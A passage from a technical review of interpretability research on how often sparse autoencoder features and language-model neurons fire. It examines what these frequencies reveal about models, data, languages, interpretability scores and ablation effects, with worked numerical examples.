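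Michaud and colleagues worked out when this is likely to happen. They assume that the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a continuous concept with n features is n^−β. A small β means that extra features keep helping a little for a long time. For example, with β = 0.05 and a concept present on 10% of tokens, the 10,000th feature would reduce the average loss by

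$$0.1 \times 0.05 \times 10{,}000^{-1.05} \approx 3\times 10^{-7}$$

Ignoring the sparsity penalty, that is as much as a first feature would gain on a concept that occurs once in about 3 million tokens. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts grows in proportion to the number of features, N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, doubling N would increase the number of concepts found by about 62%. In one simulation with a single continuous concept, an autoencoder with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

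It is unclear whether this happens in practice. Michaud and colleagues infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 from the Gemma Scope curves, but this seems inconsistent with their formula, in which the slope should equal −(1 + α). The curves have slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, so α would be negative and the problem wouldn't arise. However, the curves could become steeper at higher ranks, and the distortions the researchers mention could also hide the true α.

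Their other evidence also suggests that the problem may be mild, though they leave the question open. When the strength of a continuous concept varied as well as its position, as it probably does in real models, extra features stopped helping beyond about two per dimension. They also found few of the nearly identical feature directions in Gemma Scope that a crowded circle would produce.

### Does the frequency describe the model or the data?

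An autoencoder's features reflect both the model and the text that produced its activations. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a widely used autoencoder for GPT-2 small mostly reconstruct common single tokens. The most common tokens each get their own feature, and less common ones share a feature with similar tokens. A feature that fires on every instance of one token, and on nothing else, fires as often as that token appears in the text.

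They attribute this to the training data, in which a few short sequences are far more common than the rest. To address this, they gave the autoencoder a table with one learned vector per token. The autoencoder adds the current token's vector to its reconstruction without using any features. In the autoencoders with a table, fewer than 5% of features responded strongly to any single token.

Another way to test the data's role is to train an autoencoder on a model that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues made one by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of their trained language model, which kept the same set of numbers. The autoencoder still found many single-token features. It also found features that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of those.

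A network with random weights still produces a different vector for each token, so an autoencoder can learn a single-token feature, such as one for "file", whose frequency would match the word's. A match between a feature's frequency and a concept's base rate is therefore no evidence that the model learned the concept.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on Pythia models of many sizes. In many settings, autoencoders for untrained models got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained ones. This is compatible with the earlier result because Bricken and colleagues looked for features with meanings beyond single tokens, while an automated score can be high for a feature that just detects a word. Heap and colleagues recommend also measuring how abstract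 features are.

Features can look meaningful even when the autoencoder has learned little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) restricted the features' directions or activation patterns to random values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, though they explained about 71% of the variance. In a case like that, most of the frequencies in the histogram don't belong to any true feature.

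Changing a feature and looking at the output gives better evidence about the model. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic-script feature's activation, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. The autoencoder's training never used the model's predictions, so patterns in the text alone are unlikely to explain this effect. They also found a feature in a second language model whose activations had a 0.91 correlation with the original feature's. That is weaker evidence on this question, because both models learned from the same data.

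Sometimes a feature's frequency is most useful as a measurement of the data. One of Bricken and colleagues' features fires on "pone", "pgen" and "pcbi", abbreviations for PLOS scientific journals in citations, and is active on 0.02% of tokens. The larger of its two groups of activations occurs only on these abbreviations, so at least half of its firings should be correct. If so, the abbreviations make up at least 0.02% × 0.5 of tokens, or one in 10,000, even if the feature misses some of them. The researchers took this as a sign that their training text leaned heavily towards science.

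## What is learned by counting separately for each kind of input?

Suppose 1% of the tokens in a corpus are French, and two units each fire on 1% of all tokens. One fires on every French token and nothing else, and the other fires on tokens at random. Their activation frequencies are equal, but counting French and non-French tokens separately distinguishes them. The first unit fires on 100% of French tokens and 0% of the rest, while the second fires on about 1% of each.

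The total is a weighted average of the separate counts. If s_k is the share of the corpus that belongs to kind k, and f_k is the unit's frequency on that kind, then

$$f = s_1 f_1 + s_2 f_2 + \dots + s_K f_K$$

For the French unit this is 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 0%, and for the random unit it is 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 1%. The weights describe the corpus and not the unit, so a different mix of text changes the frequency of a unit that hasn't changed:

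| French share of the corpus | French unit | Random unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 20% | 1% |

The same French unit would look dead in a corpus without French and dense in one that is 20% French.

### One count for each token

The finest division gives every token in the model's vocabulary its own count. In 2023, Voita and colleagues recorded which tokens each neuron in the OPT models fired on, over more than 5 million tokens of text. They called a neuron a token detector if it passed three steps:

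1. Between one and five different tokens account for at least 95% of the neuron's firings.
2. Of the tokens that trigger the neuron, keep those on which it fires at least 95% of the times they occur.
3. The tokens kept in step 2 still account for at least 95% of the firings.

Step 2 sets a minimum recall for each token, and step 3 sets a minimum precision for the group. Suppose a neuron fires 100 times, 60 on "weather" and 40 on "Weather". If it fires on every "weather" but on only half the occurrences of "Weather", step 2 drops "Weather". The remaining token accounts for only 60% of the firings, so the neuron fails step 3.

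The 66B model had 5,351 token detectors, or about one in 440 of its neurons. Most responded to variants of a single word, such as "he", "him" and "himself". No layer had detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers covered over 10,000, because each layer mostly covered tokens that the layers below it did not.

In over 80% of the detectors, the output vector points away from the tokens that trigger the neuron. The "weather" neuron promotes "patterns" and "conditions" as next tokens and suppresses "weather" itself. A count by token can identify what switches a neuron on, but it doesn't show that part of the neuron's effect is to remove that information.

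Rare tokens can pass step 2 by luck. If a neuron really fires on 90% of a token's occurrences, it has a 39% chance of reaching 95% when the token occurs 20 times in the sample, but only about a 1% chance when it occurs 200 times. The results also depend on the model's design. OPT's 350M model applies layer normalisation after each block instead of before it, and its neurons did not specialise in a few tokens as those of the other models did. Single-token units also occur outside OPT, as Dooms and Wilhelm found many among the features of a GPT-2 autoencoder in 2025.

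### One count for each position

Some of OPT's neurons never fired except at the first few positions of a context, which led Voita and colleagues to count by position as well. They used contexts of T = 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and code. With f_p as a neuron's frequency at position p and f as its overall frequency, they computed

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p\log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

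The mutual information between position and firing measures how much knowing the position helps to predict whether the neuron fires. A neuron that fires on a random half of all tokens fires equally often at every position, so its mutual information is 0. A neuron that fires on every token in the first half of the context and never in the second half also has a frequency of 50%, but its mutual information is log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms.

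Voita and colleagues kept neurons that scored above 0.05. This cut-off can exclude neurons that fire rarely, even when position completely determines their firing, because the score can't exceed the entropy of a neuron's on/off value. With natural logarithms, a neuron that fires at exactly the first four positions scores only 0.014. A neuron that fires only at the start of the context would have to cover at least 18 positions to pass. The published results therefore probably leave out many neurons of the kind that prompted the search.

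Some of the neurons that passed oscillate, switching on and off over successive ranges of positions. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of these have similar patterns, each shifted relative to the next, so that together they cover every position. Oscillating neurons are the most common kind in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models have none. Many neurons in the larger models have simpler patterns, such as firing only after a certain position.

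Voita and colleagues also trained two small models from scratch, one without any built-in information about position. That model still developed position neurons, but no oscillating ones. In the ordinary model, the oscillating neurons appeared only late in training, between 150,000 and 300,000 batches.

The formula divides text by distance from the start of the context. Sentences can start anywhere in the context, so the formula would miss a neuron that fires at the start of every sentence. The tests on Gemma 2's dense features, described earlier, also measured distance from the last full stop.

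### One count for each language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a score for how unevenly a neuron fires across languages. They call it language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. They ran LLaMA-2 and BLOOM models over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of up to seven languages and measured each neuron's frequency p_k in language k. The score is the entropy of these frequencies after they have been scaled to add up to 1:

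$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

A neuron that fires in only one language scores 0. One that fires equally often in all K languages scores ln K, the maximum.

Suppose a neuron fires on 20% of tokens in one language and on 1% in each of two others. Dividing each frequency by their sum, 22%, gives scaled values of 0.909, 0.045 and 0.045, and a score of 0.37 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). A second neuron that fires on 0.2%, 0.01% and 0.01% has the same scaled values, so it also scores 0.37, although it fires a hundred times less often. The mutual information formula, if applied to languages, would give the two neurons different scores, 0.058 and 0.0005.

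A neuron's frequency in a language is its recall for that language, and the scaled value is the precision it would have in a corpus with equal amounts of every language. In such a corpus, the neuron with frequencies of 20%, 1% and 1% would have a precision of 91% for the first language. If that language made up only 1% of the text, the precision would be 17%, so most of the neuron's firings would be in other languages. A low LAPE score therefore doesn't mean that a neuron fires mainly on one language in ordinary text.

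Because the score ignores overall frequency, Tang and colleagues added a cut-off. To be called language-specific, a neuron must have a score in the lowest 1% and a frequency in that language above the 95th percentile of all the frequencies they measured. In LLaMA-2 70B that percentile was 51.5%, so both neurons in the example would fail, and a language-specific neuron counts as active on more than half of the tokens in its language.

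To test the selection, they set the chosen neurons to zero. The models became worse at predicting text in the matching language, with little effect on most others. In LLaMA-2 70B, GPT-4's average rating of the model's Chinese answers fell from 4.30 out of 10 to 2.46 when the Chinese neurons were set to zero. With a random set of neurons at zero instead, the rating was 4.18. Related languages were harder to separate. Setting the French neurons to zero reduced the rating for Spanish from 3.51 to 2.29, nearly as low as the 2.01 that resulted from setting the Spanish neurons to zero.

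The method found only 836 neurons for English in LLaMA-2 70B and about 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language. Tang and colleagues speculate that English needs fewer neurons of its own because it dominates the model. The English count could also be low because the neurons that handle English fire on other languages too, which would make their frequencies too similar across languages for the method to select them.

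### Cut-offs and choices of language

Researchers have since applied the score to many more models and changed the cut-offs. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) covered 21 languages, and *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) covered 18. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) used the score to choose which neurons to train further. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to programming languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to sparse autoencoder features.

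| Study | Units | Lowest frequency allowed in the unit's language | How selective the unit must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues; Rahmanisa and colleagues | Neurons | 95th percentile (51.5% in LLaMA-2 70B) | Lowest 1% of scores |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Neurons | 95th percentile | Lowest 1% to 5% |
| *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement* | Neurons | 95th percentile | Lowest 5% |
| Kargaran and colleagues | Neurons | 95th percentile (53.1% and 55.4% in two models) | By default the same number, about 400, for each language |
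| Andrylie and colleagues | Features | 10% of tokens, and active in 98% of examples | No other language reaches half the highest frequency |

A unit that fires on 20% of French tokens and never elsewhere could qualify under the rules for features but not under the rules for neurons. The two rules for features overlap when a unit fires evenly across tokens. Andrylie and colleagues' examples average about 40 tokens, so a feature that fires at random on 10% of tokens would be active in 98.5% of the examples. The rule about examples mainly excludes features that fire in bursts, such as one for a topic that appears in only some French texts.

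These autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B have 131,072 features per layer and keep 32 active on each token, so the average feature fires on 0.024% of tokens. The rule about tokens is strict because it requires a language-specific feature to fire about 400 times as often as the average within its own language. Its total frequency may still be far below the usual cut-off for dense features. For example, a feature that fires on 10% of tokens in one of 15 equally common languages and nowhere else has a total frequency of 0.67%.

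A percentile rule selects the units that fire most unevenly across kinds of input, even if none of them is very uneven. Kargaran and colleagues counted how often neurons fired on eleven programming languages and English, and the procedure gave them a set of neurons for every language. But switching off the sets for C# and Java in Llama 3.1 8B did nearly as much damage to the other languages as to C# and Java. These are also the two programming languages that the model represents most like the others. The selection step alone would not have revealed that these sets were barely specific to their languages, and Kargaran and colleagues warn that the method depends heavily on its thresholds.

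*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the score also depends on which languages are compared. Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of Hindi and Marathi tokens, which use the same script, and on 2% of English and French tokens. It scores 0.28 when Hindi, English and French are compared, and 0.84 when Marathi is added, even though the neuron has not changed.

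### Language or script?

Andrylie and colleagues found 540 language-specific features among the roughly two million in their Llama autoencoders, mostly in the middle and late layers. Counting how often each language's features fired in a text identified the text's language almost as accurately as fastText, a standard classifier. Neurons chosen with the original method did poorly at this in the Llama model but about as well as features in Gemma 2.

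The label "specific" describes how often a feature fires, not how strongly. One Japanese-specific feature fires strongly on parts of Bulgarian words, and a Turkish-specific feature also responds to verb endings in Romance languages. Both can be called specific because they rarely fire outside their main language, even though some of those firings are among their strongest.

Gurgurov and colleagues counted far more neurons for languages that don't use the Latin script than for languages that do. In Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest 1% of scores included 1,492 neurons for Tibetan, 781 for Hindi and 681 for Chinese, but 269 for French and 61 for English. Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's set, while languages in other scripts shared few with languages in the Latin script. These patterns could reflect differences between the languages or just between their scripts.

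Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, separated the two explanations by converting text in languages such as Hindi, Russian and Chinese into Latin letters, which changed the script but kept the sentences. They then selected neurons and features again and compared the selections by Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

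The units for a language's own script and those for its romanised version typically had a similarity below 0.3, while the romanised units and the English ones had a similarity close to zero. Romanised Hindi therefore has mostly different units from ordinary Hindi and almost entirely different units from English. The researchers describe the sets as nearly disjoint, which is a little strong for the highest values, since two equally large sets with a similarity of 0.3 share 46% of their members.

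They also shuffled the words within each sentence, which keeps the script but breaks the grammar. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Chinese, the similarity often stayed above 0.7. At that level, two sets of equal size share at least 82% of their members. Some features for Latin-script languages were less stable.

Shuffling is a useful control because a hard cut-off exaggerates small changes. With a cut-off of 53%, a neuron whose frequency falls from 55% to 51% drops out of the set. Shuffled text is subject to the same cut-offs, yet most of the sets stay intact, so the cut-offs alone can't explain the effect of romanisation. But the researchers reran the whole selection on each version of the corpus, and romanising changed many languages at once, so some units may have dropped out because the comparison languages had changed. Romanising one language at a time would show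 whether this happened.

Poor understanding of romanised text doesn't seem to explain the result, because the pattern persisted in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which translate romanised text fairly well. Tang and colleagues had earlier found a hint of the same pattern. With its Simplified Chinese neurons switched off, LLaMA-2 70B answered a Simplified Chinese question in a mixture of English and Traditional characters, so the change had impaired its use of the script more than its use of the language.

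Script explains only part of the results, however. The minority of units that qualified in both scripts were the best at predicting a language's family, grammar and sound system. Verma and colleagues also set the neurons that survived shuffling to zero, which multiplied the 1B Llama model's perplexity on Hindi by 2.79. Doing the same to random neurons multiplied it by 1.06.

### What "above zero" means behind a SiLU gate

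Most of the neurons in these studies are gated. Tang and colleagues count a gated neuron as active when its gate's output is above zero, and later studies generally do the same. A neuron that is "active on 55% of French tokens" therefore has a gate output above zero on 55% of them.

The count ignores the up branch, but Gerstner and Schütze (2025) stress in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that its sign also matters. A neuron's gate could be positive equally often in French and English while the neuron pushes in opposite directions in the two languages. LAPE would then score the neuron as completely unselective.

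Counting only positive gate outputs can miss neurons that respond to one language. A neuron whose gate output is about −0.28 on French text and almost exactly 0 on everything else affects only French, but its frequency is 0% in every language. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) shows that models use these negative values. Setting only the negative pre-activations of certain neurons to zero sharply reduced scores on grammar tests and did less harm on other tasks. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which uses LAPE as a baseline for its own method of steering a model between languages, notes that the LAPE score is sensitive to the rule for what counts as active.

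Mondal and colleagues tried counting a neuron as active only above a 90th-percentile threshold, instead of above zero, and this selected largely different neurons from LAPE's. The percentile has to come from a wider distribution than the neuron's own activations in the language, as their formula has it, because otherwise every neuron would have a frequency of 10% in every language. They also argue that setting a neuron to zero doesn't fully switch it off, since setting it to its 10th percentile does more damage, but their evidence is mixed. On Vietnamese questions, Llama 3.1's exact-match score fell from 41 to 32 with zeros and to 10 with the 10th percentile, but on Hindi questions it fell from 38 to 23 with zeros and only to 37 with the 10th percentile.

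### The categories come from the researcher

The same count works for any set of labels. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) records how often each gate is above zero on speech, separately for each combination of language and emotion. It uses only recordings whose emotion the model recognised correctly. Sorting the same recordings by the speaker's age might have identified "age neurons" among the same units.

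A difference in counts between labels can also come from something else that differs between the texts. Kargaran and colleagues took their English from Wikipedia and their programming languages from GitHub, so a neuron that responds to ordinary prose in any language would look specific to English. Using Wikipedia for every language, as Tang and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the Wikipedias in different languages cover different subjects.

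A unit can be selective in a way that the labels don't capture. If a neuron fires only on legal text, in every language, and each language's sample contains the same share of legal text, its frequencies will be equal and its LAPE score will be the highest possible. Counting by subject instead would pick it out. A high LAPE score therefore shows only that a unit fires about equally often in each of the categories the researcher supplied.

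## Are units that fire often easier to interpret, or more important to the model?

How often a unit fires is much easier to measure than whether a person can tell what it responds to or how much the model relies on it, so frequency is an attractive substitute for both. Autoencoder features that fire extremely rarely or very often tend to be hard to interpret, but most units lie between these extremes, where there is less evidence and it is easy to misread.

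### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that reappear when a model is retrained from a different random start. They ran five such copies of GPT-2 over 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy with the most correlated activations, then subtracted the correlation that randomly mixed neurons would give. They called a neuron universal if the remainder averaged more than 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, and in GPT-2 small about 4% did.

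Universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. One fires when the previous token contains a comma, and another fires in medical texts. They also fired less often than most neurons in the same layer, counting any output above zero as firing. Their biases were large and negative, so their pre-activations were usually well below zero. The pre-activations occasionally rose far above zero, giving them very high skewness and kurtosis. Other neurons typically had a skewness near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a normal distribution.

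This is good evidence that neurons with a clear role tend to fire rarely, but it doesn't show that rarely firing neurons tend to have a clear role. Even if all 1,253 universal neurons were among the quarter of GPT-2 medium's neurons that fire least, they would make up only 5% of that quarter.

In theory, rare concepts should be easier to separate because they overlap with other concepts less often. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model stores two concepts in opposite directions along one line. If both are present, with strengths 1.0 and 0.8, they mostly cancel, and the autoencoder recovers 0.2 and 0. If only one is present, the autoencoder recovers it exactly. When two such concepts occur independently, each on 10% of tokens, the second interferes with the first on 10% of the first's tokens. If each occurs on only 0.1% of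 tokens, that share falls to 0.1%. The paper's proof of full recovery assumes that almost no token has more than one concept. Autoencoders for language models usually have dozens of features active on each token, so the proof probably doesn't apply to them, but by the same reasoning rarer concepts should still suffer less interference.

### Matching on frequency can hide a difference

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether stable features, meaning those that reappear in separately trained autoencoders, are easier to interpret. The features came from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. In their test, a language model is given five stretches of protein, four centred on places where the feature fires and one intruder, and has to pick the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and a feature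 passes at 50% accuracy.

They first compared the most and least stable features, matched on frequency, and found no difference in interpretability. The matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no feature was clearly interpretable, so interpretability varied too little for stability to predict it.

They then sampled features between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency. Of the 17 stable features in this sample, 9 passed the test, compared with 8 of the other 124. A larger check used 12,204 features from 21 layers and a list of known biological concepts instead of a language model. Selecting stable features multiplied the share that matched a concept by 1.97 between the 20th and 60th percentiles, and by 1.88 below the 20th. In the two most frequently firing fifths of features, the factors were 1.08 and 1.03, indistinguishable from no effect.

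Jedryszek and Crook note that they chose the band knowing where stability helps, so the first set of numbers probably makes the band look better than it is. The test is also narrow. A simple rule based only on which amino acids the feature fired on picked the intruder 36.3% of the time, slightly more often than the language model (34.3%). So "interpretable" in this test mostly means that the feature fires on one kind of amino acid.

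Frequency is a confounder in this kind of comparison, because it is related both to stability and to interpretability and can create or hide a link between them. The invented numbers below show how:

| | Stable features that pass | Unstable features that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 40 of 100 (40%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Frequent | 18 of 900 (2%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| All | 58 of 1,000 (5.8%) | 92 of 1,000 (9.2%) |

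Overall, the unstable features look better, but only because most of the stable ones are frequent. Matching, or pairing each stable feature with an unstable one of similar frequency, corrects the misleading total, but the result depends on the frequencies of the pairs. If all the pairs are frequent, the comparison gives 2% for both groups. Stratifying, or comparing the features within separate frequency bands, shows that stability matters a lot among rare features but not among frequent ones.

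Matching works well when frequency is a nuisance variable and both groups cover the same range of frequencies. For example, if researchers remove a neuron to test whether it has a special role, a fair comparison is to remove another neuron that fires about as often and as strongly. A randomly chosen neuron might almost never fire, and nearly any other neuron would look important next to it. Stratifying is safer when the difference under study may depend on frequency, provided each band has enough units.

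Sometimes a comparison should not control for frequency. If a new training method makes features clearer by splitting broad ones into several rarer ones, comparing only features of equal frequency would hide the improvement. The same concern applies to the finding that wider autoencoders have less sensitive features, because reweighting for frequency may have removed part of the real effect of width.

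### Rare units drop out of the test

Most tests of interpretability need examples of a unit firing, and researchers often skip units with too few. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, selected features involved in recalling which country a city is in, then kept only those active in at least eight contexts. This removed 40% of the 12,900 features from a ReLU autoencoder, 59% of the 2,828 from a TopK autoencoder and 52% of the 3,654 from a Matryoshka autoencoder. For autoencoders trained on an image model, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) requires a feature to be active on at least eight images in each of two sets and to have a measurable effect on the output when removed.

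These rules are reasonable because nobody can interpret a unit from one example. However, if a study that uses them finds that interpretability doesn't depend on frequency, the finding applies only to the units that met them.

Requiring a minimum number of activations can even turn a measure of interpretability into a measure of frequency. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) count a feature as interpretable if its activation exceeds 15 in at least four contexts within 10 million tokens. A feature that does this once per million tokens on average, in separate contexts, has a 99% chance of qualifying, while one that does it once per 10 million tokens has a 2% chance. Their autoencoder had 5,319 qualifying features and a TopK autoencoder had 2,916, which mainly shows that more features in theirs fire strongly and often enough to qualify. GPT-4o's separate ratings of 100 features from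 each autoencoder are better evidence about clarity, and they differed much less, at 4.44 against 4.15 on a scale of 1 to 5.

### Equal numbers of active and silent texts

Researchers often test an explanation of a unit by giving a judge some texts on which the unit fires and some on which it doesn't, then checking whether the explanation fits only the texts on which it fires. In work on chunk-level autoencoders, Wang and colleagues used four active and four inactive passages for each of 1,000 features. Their score is the harmonic mean of the share of active passages that the explanation matches and the share of inactive passages that it doesn't match.

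Take an explanation that matches 90% of the tokens on which a unit fires (hits) and 10% of those on which it is silent (false alarms). With equal numbers of each, it scores 0.9. Now apply it to a million tokens of ordinary text, for a unit that fires on one token in 10,000:

- The unit fires on 100 tokens, and the explanation matches 90 of them.
- The unit is silent on 999,900 tokens, and the explanation matches 99,990 of them.
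- The explanation therefore picks out 100,080 tokens, and the unit fires on 90 of these, or about 0.09%.

In general, with hit rate h, false-alarm rate a and frequency f, the share of picked-out tokens on which the unit fires is

$$\frac{h f}{h f + a(1-f)}$$

This share is the unit's recall for whatever concept the explanation describes. The score on the balanced test stays the same while the recall collapses:

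| Unit's frequency | Score on the balanced test | Share of picked-out tokens on which the unit fires |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.9 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.9 | 0.09% |

An explanation like this is usually too broad, such as "non-English text" for a unit that fires only on one Arabic prefix. In the last row, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009% for half of the tokens the explanation picks out to be correct. A few inactive texts can't test for a rate that low, because an explanation with a 10% false-alarm rate would still reject all four of them 66% of the time. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 0.009% would take about 33,000 inactive tokens without a false alarm.

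The problem is milder for whole passages, because a unit is more likely to be active somewhere in a passage than on a given token. If the firings are scattered, a unit that fires on one token in 10,000 is active in about 1.3% of 128-token passages. The same explanation would then be right on about 10% of the passages it picked out.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 scoring methods for this kind of weakness. Starting from a unit and its correct concept, they made the concept too broad by attaching its label to twice as many inputs, chosen at random, or too narrow by deleting half of the labels. A useful score should fall in both cases. Only five methods passed:

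- correlation
- cosine similarity
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall
- intersection over union, the number of inputs with both a firing and the concept divided by the number with either
- the area under the precision–recall curve

Balanced scores barely penalize overly broad explanations of units that rarely fire. Suppose a unit fires on 0.01% of inputs and an explanation labels exactly those inputs. If the explanation labelled twice as many inputs, including all the original ones, only half of them would make the unit fire, and F1 would fall from 1 to 0.67. Balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of silent inputs rejected, would fall only from 1 to 0.99995. For a unit that fires on 10% of inputs, it would fall to 0.94, so this flaw in the score is easy to miss when testing frequent units.

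The choice of inputs matters as well as the formula. Correlation passed on a uniform random sample but failed when half of the inputs were the unit's strongest examples, a sampling method Bricken and colleagues also used. Oikarinen and colleagues then tested how well each score ranked correct explanations above wrong ones for neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. Correlation scored 0.88 out of 1 with random sampling and 0.66 when the strongest examples were overrepresented.

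F1 also depends on frequency, but in the opposite direction. An explanation that matches every token has an F1 of 2f/(1 + f), which is 0.67 for a unit that fires on half of all tokens and 0.0002 for one that fires on one in 10,000. Frequent units can therefore seem better explained even when the explanation is worthless. Anyone comparing F1 scores across frequencies should also report the score of this trivial explanation.

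### How often, how strongly and with what effect

A unit's importance to the model depends on more than how often it fires. Here are two invented features whose directions have the same length. The last two rows show how much setting the feature to zero raises the model's loss.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 20% | 0.5% |
| Activation when active | 0.1 | 8 |
| Total activation per 1,000 tokens | 20 | 40 |
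| Total squared activation per 1,000 tokens | 2 | 320 |
| Rise in loss per firing | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Rise in loss averaged over all tokens | 0.0002 | 0.0015 |

Feature A fires 40 times as often as feature B, but B contributes twice as much total activation. If a feature's direction is perpendicular to the others, removing it adds its squared activation to the reconstruction error. By that measure, B is 160 times as important.

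Bricken and colleagues drew expected value plots to take account of how strongly a feature fires. They multiplied the height of each bar in a histogram of activations by the activation level, so that the area of each bar shows how much of the feature's total activation comes from that level. In the earlier simplification of their Arabic-script feature, 23% of firings were weak and mostly wrong. If the weak firings had an activation of 0.5 and the strong ones 6, the weak ones would account for only 2.4% of the total activation. With these values, weighting firings by size would raise the feature's precision from 81% to 96%.

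Total activation still doesn't measure a unit's effect. A unit that outputs 5 on every token has a very large total, but replacing it with its average would change nothing. Setting it to zero could do a lot of damage, because later layers have adapted to the constant. The measured effect of a unit, especially one that fires often, can therefore depend on whether researchers set it to zero or to its average.

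The last two rows of the table are linked because setting a silent unit to zero changes nothing. The average effect is therefore the frequency times the effect per firing, provided that the latter includes any changes to later tokens. A rare unit can matter a great deal on the few texts where it fires and hardly at all on average. Someone shrinking a model would probably care about the average, while someone checking how it handles a rare but dangerous request would care about the effect per firing.

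### Removing and steering units

Some methods treat frequency as a sign of importance. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses it as one measure of which neurons matter for the data a model should forget. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes SAIF, which picks features by differences in how often they fire, and STA, which also uses differences in how strongly they fire. Using a difference avoids picking units that fire constantly on everything, but it still favours frequent ones. A feature whose firing rate rises from 50% to 56% shows a larger difference than one that rises from 0% to 2%, even though the second is far more specific.

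Frequency also affects the results of removal experiments. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compared a good autoencoder with a degraded one on 22 known features. For 17 of the 22, removing the matching feature from the degraded autoencoder had exactly zero effect because that feature did not fire on any of the 500 test samples. In one case the feature's direction was almost correct, with a cosine of 0.92 to the true one. A zero effect may therefore mean only that the unit did not fire on the test inputs.

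*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes GPT-2 features whose effects are confined to a few inputs. It uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Some features fire when one particular name is the right answer. Removing such a feature cut the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.67 logits (the units of the model's raw scores) on that name's prompts, and had almost no effect on other prompts. If the name were right on one prompt in ten, the average drop over all prompts would be only about 0.07. Even removing fifteen such features at once left the model correct on 98% of prompts, so a feature can have a measurable effect without being necessary for the right answer.

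Universal neurons seem to matter more than their number suggests. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the search in five GPT-2 small models at three points in training and found that about 5% of neurons were universal. Setting these neurons to zero changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing non-universal neurons did, especially in the first layer. If universal neurons fire as rarely as Gurnee and colleagues found, then neurons that fire relatively rarely can have a large effect, but this study didn't measure frequency. The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. According to the paper, the comparison removed all non-universal neurons, which would be about 95% of the total. That would very likely change the predictions a lot, so the comparison set was probably smaller.

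A single number for a feature's effect can also hide how much that effect varies between contexts. Hoang and colleagues removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B, each in many contexts, and compared how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Few features changed the scores in a consistent direction. Averaging the changes themselves, rather than their sizes, could therefore make a feature that matters every time it fires look unimportant.

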